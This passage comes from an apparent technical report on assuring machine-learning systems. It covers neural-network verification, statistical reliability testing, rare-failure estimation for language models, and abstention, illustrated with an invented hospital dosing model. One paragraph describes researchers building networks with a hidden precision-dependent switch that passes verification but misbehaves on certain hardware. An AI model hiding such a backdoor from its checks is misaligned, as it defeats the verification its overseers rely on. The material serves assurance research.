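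VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but the vision transformers were much harder to verify despite being about 2,000 times smaller. Some of VGG16's properties allow a change to only one pixel, so a verifier can tell whether most of the neurons will be on or off. The vision transformers were harder partly because they combine numbers in more complicated ways than a ReLU does. Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

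Most of the image properties are also narrow. Each is a claim that no small change to one photograph will alter the answer, so a proof covers that photograph and slightly changed versions of it, but not another photograph of the same object.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network had to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 57% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for 35%. For a network that had to withstand changes of only up to 2/255, the corresponding figures were 84% and 66%.

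#### Catching a false proof

The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. But they usually didn't know the right answer in advance, so they could catch a false proof only if another tool produced a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the overall winner proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with easily found counterexamples, so any mistakes among the other 77 were unlikely to be caught. On other benchmarks, ACT had ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

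One remedy is to include problems with known answers. In 2026, a benchmark did this with 100 networks built from logic puzzles, using much the same construction that Katz and colleagues used in their proof. Four tools got every answer right. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to supply a proof that other software can check.

#### Counterexamples that exist only within a tolerance

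The 2026 competition also changed its rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification, to make up for rounding. In the worked example, the lowest possible y is exactly 0.1, so "y is at least 0.1" is a true property. But if x₂ is 0.30001, just outside the permitted region, y can be 0.09999. Under the earlier rules, one tool could submit this point as a counterexample while another proved the property, and both could count as correct.

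A counterexample's input must now lie inside the region with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software, and check the output. If the output breaks the property without any allowance, the counterexample is accepted. If it breaks the property only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the standard software also rounds its numbers.

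### When the deployed program rounds its numbers

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the worked example, y is exactly 0.1 when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3. In single precision (about seven decimal digits), a computer calculates 0.4 − 0.3 as 0.09999999, which is less than its stored value for 0.1. The program therefore violates the property that y is at least 0.1, even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

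Rounding in the verifier can also produce a false proof. The linear bound in that example was exactly 0, too low to prove that y is above 0. In double precision (about 16 digits), it comes out as 0.00000000000000006, and a verifier that ignores rounding error would accept that as a proof. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Many later tools avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

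That makes the proof correct for the network as defined mathematically, but Szász and colleagues show that it may still be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer. They attribute this more to the order of operations than to rounding alone. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network may give different outputs for the same input.

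They then exploited this by building networks with a hidden switch that depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, so that the network behaves well in theory but badly on a particular kind of machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

How much this matters depends on who built the network. In the worked example, y must be above 0, and the proof shows that it is at least 0.1. That margin is about a million times larger than the rounding error in such a small calculation. If the supplier is honest, a comfortable margin is probably a reasonable precaution, although errors can build up over many layers. A margin does not protect against a supplier who wants to hide something, because the two versions of a network can differ by any amount, as Szász and colleagues show.

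A more reliable approach is to verify the program that actually runs. Bak and Tran made this possible for ACAS Xu by rounding every input to a point on a grid. The analyst can then run the real program on each grid point and doesn't have to reason about the neurons. Rounding reduces performance somewhat, and the method is practical only when there are few inputs. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which lets designers put a firm limit on the rounding error.

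### What the hospital could prove

If the invented dosing model were a small network with five numerical inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, current tools could probably prove or disprove many of its properties in minutes. The simplest property is that the dose never exceeds a set maximum. A more useful one is that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one whose blood already clots more slowly never gets the higher dose. Checking this property requires comparing two runs of the same network, and a new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can express it.

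The hospital shouldn't assume that training has ensured such properties. The 2026 competition included 50 instances of this general kind for the ACAS Xu networks, in which an output should only move in one direction. Four tools found violations in all 50.

A proof can make the hospital's limit of one harmful dose in 100,000 easier to meet, though it can't by itself show that the model meets it. Suppose specialists agree that doses of 2 to 4 milligrams are harmless for every patient in some region of inputs, and a verifier proves that the model always stays within that range there. The failure rate in that region is zero. If 80% of cases fall inside it, the model can fail on as many as one in 20,000 of the others and still meet the overall limit. Checking a rate of one in 20,000 takes far fewer tests than checking one in 100,000.

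The verifier cannot check whether the specialists chose the right range. They may have chosen the wrong one, just as the ACAS Xu researchers chose a property that they later decided was unnecessary. The proof also assumes that the numbers reaching the network describe the right patient in the right units. Finally, a limit on one dose does not show how ten days of such doses will affect a patient. Bak and Tran exposed the same gap for aircraft.

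### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal, is an ambitious attempt to close these gaps. It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Bak and Tran's study did this on a small scale, with equations of flight as the world model, a 500-foot limit as the specification and a backward search as the verifier.

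The world model is likely to be the hardest part. In a very crude one for the blood thinner, a patient's clotting result equals the daily dose multiplied by their sensitivity, and a safe result is between 2 and 3. If sensitivity ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the least sensitive patients need at least 10 milligrams and the most sensitive can tolerate at most 5, so no single dose is provably safe for everyone. If an early blood test narrows one patient's sensitivity to between 0.34 and 0.46, a dose of 6 milligrams is provably safe, with a result between 2.04 and 2.76.

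A proof may be impossible unless the model is narrowed to exclude some cases. The proven property can then fail for a case outside the narrower model. For example, a patient with a sensitivity of 0.6 who was wrongly placed in the narrow range would have a result of 3.6, and the mathematics would not reveal the mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby give such proposals a single sentence, in which they call them speculative. This follows from their wider argument that engineers can't assure that a component has no serious faults without a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider this infeasible at present for AI because its workings come from training and are opaque. They would rather assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means.

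The point about opacity seems weaker than the rest. Nobody understands what the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are doing, yet several programs can prove what the network will never advise. A verifier can work from the network's parameters without an explanation of them. The point about hazards is much stronger, because no verifier can detect a danger that is missing from both the specification and the world model.

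Supporters of the proposal can reasonably reply that its guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, so it isn't meant to cover what the model omits. The alternative also needs a model. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss ways to enforce acceptable behaviour "given a model of the world", and a component that blocks dangerous doses must rely on assumptions about which doses are dangerous. The disagreement is therefore about how much has to be modelled. A component that guards against one hazard needs a model of that hazard, while a proof about a general-purpose assistant would need a model of everything the assistant might affect, including people.

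Work in 2025 and 2026 supports the proposal for small systems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks with two to six variables each. Each network to be verified includes the controller, the equations of motion and a rule that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that marked states obey the safety limits and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Another benchmark asks whether a controller keeps a drone stable, and two tools settled all 80 of its instances. Its world model is a small network trained to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions, so the proofs apply to that model rather than to a real drone.

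"Speculative" is therefore too harsh for a controller with a few variables and well-understood physics. It still seems fair for a system that talks to patients, because nobody has written a model of a patient that a verifier could use and a doctor would trust.

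## Showing by testing that failures are rare

Suppose the invented hospital tests its dosing system on n patient cases and finds no harmful dose. If the failure probability per demand is p, each case has a probability of 1 − p of going well, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system exactly at the limit of one in 100,000 would get through 10,000 cases without a harmful dose about 90% of the time, so a clean result on 10,000 cases means very little. The hospital needs a test so long that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

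(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top line is about −3, and for small p the bottom line is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the dosing system it gives about 300,000 cases, or eighteen months of the hospital's proposals. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the hospital needs about 460,000 cases.

If three specialists spent five minutes each on every one of the 300,000 cases, they would need 75,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of work for one person. A proof can greatly reduce this work. In the earlier example, a verifier proved that the doses were harmless in 80% of cases, so the hospital only had to show a failure rate of one in 20,000 in the rest, which takes 60,000 cases.

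Systems that meet the safety limit can also fail the test. A vendor whose product only just meets the limit should expect it to fail. A system twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a harmful dose, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time.

### When the test finds a failure

A single harmful dose doesn't show that the system is over its limit. It does mean that the hospital needs more cases, enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing one harmful dose or none:

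(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For p = 0.00001, n is about 474,000. The same method works for any number of failures:

| Harmful doses found | Cases needed | Observed rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1,696,000 | 0.59 |

The hospital should choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans to stop at 300,000 if it has found no harmful doses, but continue to 474,000 if it has found one, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass. The system then has about a 7.6% probability of passing, so the hospital has 92.4% confidence instead of 95%.

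The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends this reasoning to give a lower limit as well as an upper one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out its two equations. For x failures in n cases, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

P(x or fewer failures in n cases) = α/2

and the lower limit is the value that solves

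P(x or more failures in n cases) = α/2

With α = 5%, one harmful dose in 300,000 cases gives an interval from about one in 12 million to one in 54,000. With no harmful doses, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval assigns half of the 5% to its lower end. A hospital that only wants an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to the upper end, which gives 3/n. The interval suits very small numbers of failures because it doesn't use the bell-curve approximation.

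### When the limit is too low to test

Multiplying 3 by 100,000 gives a large but imaginable number of cases. For aircraft the number is unimaginable. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. (By the rule of three, a clean test that gave 95% confidence would take about 340 years.)

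Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could test for a shorter time by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they repair it. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

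Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but that a computer can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with the same reliability target needs about 1.3 years of testing if it receives one input a day, and 16 days if it receives one a month. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to determine whether each answer was correct.

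The hypothetical dosing system shows how much the second reservation matters. A computer that runs a thousand cases a second would finish all 300,000 in five minutes, but the specialists would still need 40 years to review them.

Tests that are far too short to demonstrate the target can still be worth running. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have been enough to expose such a defect or rule it out.

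### What has to be true of the tests

The rule of three depends on test cases occurring in the same proportions as in real use. Bertolino and Strigini regard this as the main problem with statistical testing, because it is difficult to judge whether the proportions match. In the invented hospital with a large kidney unit, the dosing system proposed about 2.1 harmful doses in 100,000. A sample of 300,000 cases that matched the hospital's proportions would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of finding no harmful doses is 0.2%. But if the testers took their cases from a clinic where only 0.1% of patients, instead of 2%, had severe kidney disease and took the antibiotic, the same system would have a 55% chance of passing.

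The cases must also be independent. If the hospital collects 300,000 proposals by following 30,000 patients for ten days each, a patient who gets a harmful dose on the first day may well get one every day. In the worst case the hospital has only 30,000 independent cases, and its ceiling is one in 10,000. It could avoid counting the same patient repeatedly by taking one random day from each of 300,000 patients' stays. Bertolino and Strigini note that failures close together in time are often related, but that engineers can usually assume independence between whole missions.

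An oracle that misses failures weakens the result in a predictable way. If it recognises only a share s of the harmful doses, a clean test limits s × p instead of p, so the hospital needs

n ≈ 3/(s × p)

If specialists overlook half of the harmful doses, the test therefore needs twice as many cases, or 600,000. The hospital won't learn s from a clean test, so it has to measure s separately, for example with the hidden harmful doses described earlier.

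Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. If the hospital finds a harmful dose and retrains the model to prevent it, the new model may have new faults, so the count restarts from zero. A vendor that updates its model every three months will collect only 50,000 proposals per version at this hospital. Even if all of them are harmless, they show only that the rate of harmful proposals is below about one in 17,000.

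### Allowing for doubts about the tests

The 95% in these calculations means that a system over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passes meets its limit. Suppose that one in a hundred dosing systems on the market is excellent, failing once in a million cases, and that the other ninety-nine are all just over the limit. If a system chosen at random passes the 300,000-case test, the chance that it is excellent is still only about 13%.

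Calculating the probability that most people want requires a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results. Few experts can give a likelihood for every possible failure rate, and a convenient guess can make the answer look much better than it should.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from them. An expert might say only, "I am 75% confident that this system fails at most once in a million cases". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. For a clean test, that prior puts 75% on a rate of exactly one in a million and the other 25% just above the limit, where a system that should be rejected has the best chance of passing. The hospital's confidence after n clean cases is then

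0.75(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 205,000 cases. That is fewer than 300,000 because the expert's opinion counts as evidence. If the expert were only 50% confident, it would take 327,000 cases.

That calculation still assumes independent cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this too. Its model adds one number, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If that probability is 1, the system either succeeds on every case or fails on every case. A system just over the hospital's limit would then have a 99.999% chance of showing no failures, whether the test had ten cases or ten million.

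Even a small doubt about independence can reverse the result. In Salako and Zhao's examples, assessors with a 5% suspicion that test results are positively correlated at first become more confident as clean results accumulate, but then their confidence falls towards zero. Assessors who assume independence become almost certain on the same evidence, which is why Salako and Zhao warn that the assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic.

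With the invented hospital's figures, a 5% doubt means that confidence peaks at about 90% after 360,000 clean cases, then falls to 85% after a million and 43% after three million. No amount of clean testing reaches 95%. Confidence falls because even the excellent system should have produced about three harmful doses in three million cases. A record with none is more easily explained by cases that were too simple, or by specialists who weren't recognising harmful doses.

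Perfect correlation is an extreme possibility, but it fairly describes an oracle that never reports a failure. An assessor who could rule it out would get a more encouraging result. The hospital would do better to spend its money on reducing the doubt than on running millions of further tests. If checks on the specialists and the sample reduced the doubt from 5% to 0.5%, the hospital would reach 95% confidence after about 222,000 clean cases.

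A sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), adds that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none. Isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests can find failures and that the results aren't perfectly correlated. The sequel also shows that confidence no longer falls to zero if there is some chance that the software has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini think that possibility can be plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, but it isn't plausible for a trained dosing model.

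### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to apply this arithmetic to real data. A 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, which Salako and Zhao cite, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

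Waymo reported over 270 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58.

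To make the comparison, Waymo counts the crashes its cars have without a human driver, whoever was at fault. It then calculates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo (2025) also publishes the mileage, crashes and benchmark figures for download, with identifiers that link the crashes to reports made to the federal regulator.

Chance alone can't explain differences of this size. If the human benchmark is exact, 185 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 79% to 85%, and three serious crashes with a reduction anywhere from 85% to 99%. The benchmark is probably the larger source of uncertainty, because it has to describe people driving on the same kinds of road.

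The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 95% ceiling on their death rate would be about equal to the human rate. With one death, they would need 435 million miles to show that they were as safe as the average driver. To show that they had 95% fewer deaths, they would need 5.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo's headline comparison covers all crashes "causing serious or fatal injuries" (Waymo, 2026), so it doesn't show deaths separately.

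A large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many collisions cause both. But the ratio of deaths to injuries may differ between self-driving cars and human drivers. A self-driving car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills several people.

The national death rate also covers many roads unlike those in the Waymo data. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's software also changed over those miles, including through recalls, so the total doesn't measure the safety of any single version. The figures are strong evidence that the service as a whole has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have in those cities. But Waymo had to put cars on the road without drivers to collect these figures, so they could not have helped the first passengers.

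### Rare outputs of language models

The rule of three also limits what testers can show by sampling a language model's answers to a prompt one by one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety study that found no instances of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. That result shows only that the rate is below about one in 930, with 95% confidence.

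#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failures more common, counts them and then corrects for having done so. The dosing system provides a simple example. At the hospital with the kidney unit, 2% of patients have severe kidney disease and take the antibiotic, and the system harms one in 1,000 of them. A fair sample of 20,000 patients would contain about 0.4 harmful doses, so it would probably find none. If the hospital takes half of its sample from this group instead, it will find about ten. It has included these patients 25 times too often, so it counts each harmful dose as 1/25, and

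10 × (1/25) / 20,000 = 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000, close to the true figure of 2.1. The missing 0.1 comes from all the other patients, whose failures are too rare to appear in the sample. The method works well here only because the hospital knew which patients were at risk. If the danger were really in some other group, the estimate would be far too low.

Testers alter a language model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Dorman and colleagues used a related technique to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than about four million direct samples could measure, using a similar amount of computing. When they doubled the length of their runs, some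 of the lowest estimates changed by almost 100%, so those are probably right only to within a factor of about ten.

Reichherzer and colleagues studied coding mistakes in a model called Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model has to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through how long the comparison takes, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. The researchers had trained the model to make such mistakes less often. They compared the model before and after this training and applied the change in reverse, which made the mistake common, occurring in 124 of 1,024 answers. They then measured how quickly the failure rate was changing and extended that trend back to the original model.

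In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000 with about 1,000 judged answers, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. For assurance, the misses matter more than the average, because a hospital relying on the one estimate that was about eight times too low might approve a system whose failure rate was well over the limit.

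Importance sampling was even less accurate on some of the same tests. Its worst estimate was nearly 80 times too low because the altered model rarely made the mistakes that the real one made, which is the same problem as oversampling the wrong patients. The testers could detect the error because they had large direct samples, but anybody who uses these methods to avoid direct sampling won't have them.

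#### Sampling in stages

Testers can also leave the model unchanged and divide a rare event into more common steps. Suppose there are five stages on the way to a harmful answer, and one in ten of the partial answers that reach each stage gets past it. The probability of the harmful answer is then (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. Testers can estimate the probability of each step with a modest sample.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start with many partial answers of equal weight. After every few words, they group similar answers, copy answers in groups that look promising and drop some from crowded groups. They adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful answers to estimate how likely harmful answers are. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct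 on average over many runs, however they choose the groups.

The choice of groups still strongly affects how much the results vary. In a test with toxic stories, direct sampling of about a million answers estimated the true rate at 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal state early on and a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling. With random groups, 91% of runs found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself, so one run is not enough.

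Liu and colleagues' method has a practical advantage if the definition of harm changes. When they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the old definition. Estimates from Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 14% of the correct value.

The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model produce a particular word, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's staged method often performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalised heavily, a rival method that tended to estimate too high could do better. Someone deciding whether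 a system is safe enough should usually prefer overestimating the failure rate to underestimating it.

Most of these studies also fix the prompt, whereas real users send a huge variety of prompts. The overall failure rate is a sum over the operational profile, and an accurate failure rate for one prompt gives only one term of that sum.

### Lower bounds that can prove a model unsafe

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers instead of estimating the exact rate. They treat a model's possible answers to one prompt as a tree, where each branch adds a token. The model assigns a probability to every token, so multiplying these along a path gives the exact probability of that partial answer. A program searches the tree for harmful answers, guided by patterns in the model's internal state that tend to accompany harmful text. It then adds up the probabilities of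 the harmful branches it has found to get the lower bound.

This total can't exceed the true rate, because the branches don't overlap and any harmful branches the program missed would only add to the total. A poor search gives a lower total, but it is still a valid lower bound. A Clopper-Pearson limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, but this bound doesn't, because the program calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

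In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, which showed only that the rate was between 0 and about 5%. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million at one setting of how randomly the model chooses its words. At a much less random setting, the bound was about 4 in 10¹⁹, so anyone making a safety claim has to state the setting too. For another model, some bounds were valid but as low as 10⁻³⁴, too low to be of practical use.

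If a regulator allowed one harmful answer in 10 million, the bound of 6 in 10 million would prove that the model had broken the limit. If the regulator allowed one in a million, the same bound would not show whether the model met the limit, because the true rate could still be 5%. A bound of zero would mean only that the program had found no harmful answers in the part of the tree it had searched, so it would not show that the model was safe.

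The program would have to examine almost all of the tree to prove a model safe in this way. Suppose it has found harmful answers with a total probability of 6 in 10 million and has confirmed that other answers, with a total probability of 30%, are harmless. The rate of harmful answers could then be anything from 6 in 10 million to almost 70%. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, the program would have to confirm that answers making up at least 99.9999% of the probability were harmless.

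Even a proof of harm depends on the oracle. In three of the four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would also count. The proof only establishes how often the model produces text that the oracle labels harmful, and somebody still has to justify using that oracle.

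## Letting the system decline to answer

At the invented hospital with a large kidney unit, the dosing system exceeds its limit because of the 2% of patients who have severe kidney disease and take a certain antibiotic. If the system passes those patients to a pharmacist and proposes doses only for the others, its rate of harmful doses falls from about 2.1 in 100,000 to one in a million. This requires no change to the model, but it gives the pharmacists about 4,000 extra cases a year.

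A system abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it on. Abstention is easy here because the hospital knows which patients are at risk. Usually the system has to identify difficult cases by estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and those estimates may be inaccurate.

### Weighing an error against the cost of help

A rule that Chow proposed in 1970 is still the starting point. The system should answer only if

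probability of error × cost of an error < cost of passing the case on

Suppose the invented hospital values the harm from an average bad dose at $200,000, and a pharmacist's review costs $10. The two sides are equal when the probability of harm is one in 20,000. For a patient with a risk of one in a million, answering has an expected cost of 20 cents, so the system should answer. For a kidney patient with a risk of one in 1,000, the expected cost is $200, so it should pass the case on. (Andrews and Chen's rule for adopting a whole system makes a similar comparison, but with a certified ceiling on the loss.)

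Chow's rule minimises expected cost but doesn't enforce the hospital's limit on risk. A risk of one in 25,000 is four times that limit, but the system would still answer, at an expected cost of $8. Some hospitals would also refuse to put a price on a brain haemorrhage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses two alternatives that need no price for passing a case on. The hospital can set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and have the system answer as many as possible, or it can set a minimum share of cases to answer and make the error rate as low as possible.

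Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the cases by risk, answer those below a threshold and decline the rest. When the system must stay within a maximum error rate, the threshold can be higher than that maximum, because very safe cases bring the average down. If 90% of the answered patients have a risk of one in a million and the other 10% have a risk of one in 25,000, the average is about 0.5 in 100,000. This meets the hospital's limit of one in 100,000, although a tenth of these patients face four times that risk.

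### When the stated confidence is wrong

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcomes occur. Among the cases to which it assigns a risk of one in 1,000, about one in 1,000 should go wrong. Suppose the dosing model assigns its kidney patients a risk of one in 100,000 when the true figure is one in 1,000. Under Chow's rule, the system answers because the apparent expected cost of $2 is less than the $10 cost of review, but the true expected cost is $200. When the model is overconfident, the rule therefore fails to send the hospital the cases that most need review.

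*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), deep neural networks make these probabilities especially hard to estimate.

The rule doesn't need that much precision, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which passing a case on costs 0.2 and an error costs 1. The system should then answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%. The dosing system likewise only has to determine whether a patient's risk is above or below one in 20,000. But by the rule of three, checking even that would take 60,000 answered cases without a harmful dose, and some patients' risk could still be far above one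 in 20,000 when the average is below it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a model's uncertainty by using cases with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For the dosing system with a 1% error limit, it could work like this:

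1. The hospital holds out 999 cases that played no part in training, and specialists decide the right dose for each.
2. It scores each case by how badly the model fits the right answer, here the difference in milligrams between the model's dose and the specialists' dose.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as the cut-off. With n cases and an error limit of α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
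4. For each new patient, the system returns every dose whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 1.5 milligrams and the model proposes 6, the system returns the range from 4.5 to 7.5. That range has at least a 99% chance of containing the dose the specialists would have chosen.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old cases and the new one is equally likely. This holds if all 1,000 cases are drawn at random from the same population. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The range misses the right dose only if the new score is among the ten highest, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000.

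The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the ranges become large and possibly infinite, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The guarantee does require the new patients to resemble the old ones. If only the mix of patients changes, and the hospital knows how, it can reweight the old cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical-scan model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. Each infant's score then gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9. Reweighting can't help if the right answers have changed.

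#### From ranges to abstention

The simple score above gives every patient a range of the same width, so it can't show which cases the system should decline. A better score divides the difference by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the cut-off for this ratio is 3, a patient with an estimated uncertainty of 0.3 milligrams gets a range of 0.9 milligrams either way, while a patient with an uncertainty of 1.5 milligrams gets 4.5. The hospital could let the system answer only when the range is narrow.

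But the 99% guarantee is for all patients taken together, and the hospital would now be relying on the ranges for only some of them. If a fifth of the ranges are narrow and all of the errors fall among them, the error rate in the answered cases is 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking how often sets of each size contain the right answer, which is worth doing before anyone acts on narrow ranges.

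### The price of a very low error limit

The cut-off has to be one of the calibration scores. With n cases, its rank can be at most n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The hospital needs only 99 cases for a 1% limit, but at least 99,999 for a limit of one in 100,000. With one case fewer, the method can't exclude any dose, so the system would return every dose from 0 to 15 milligrams for every patient.

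Even with 99,999 cases, the result is fragile because the cut-off is the single largest score. If the specialists misread one chart and recorded a dose 12 milligrams away from the model's, every patient's range would extend 12 milligrams above and below the model's dose.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. It has only one sample, and the true error rate with that sample may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how much it varies, and their rough advice is that 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. With a 10% error limit, 1,000 cases typically lead to a true error rate between 8% and 12%. At one in 100,000 the variation is much more serious. With 99,999 cases, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is

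(1 − 0.00001)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%

A hospital that wants this chance to be only 5% needs about 300,000 cases if it uses the largest score as its cut-off. The rule of three requires the same number for a clean test, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to show that a failure is rare. Each case may also take more work, because the specialists have to work out the right dose instead of just judging whether a proposed dose is harmful.

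### Guarantees for everyone and for each group

Suppose the ranges contain the right dose for 99% of patients overall. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 belong to a small group, such as those with severe kidney disease:

| | Patients | Ranges that miss the right dose | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 5 | 99.5% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The overall guarantee holds, but the small group's error rate is ten times the limit. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more extreme case in which the sets are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which still satisfies a 90% guarantee.

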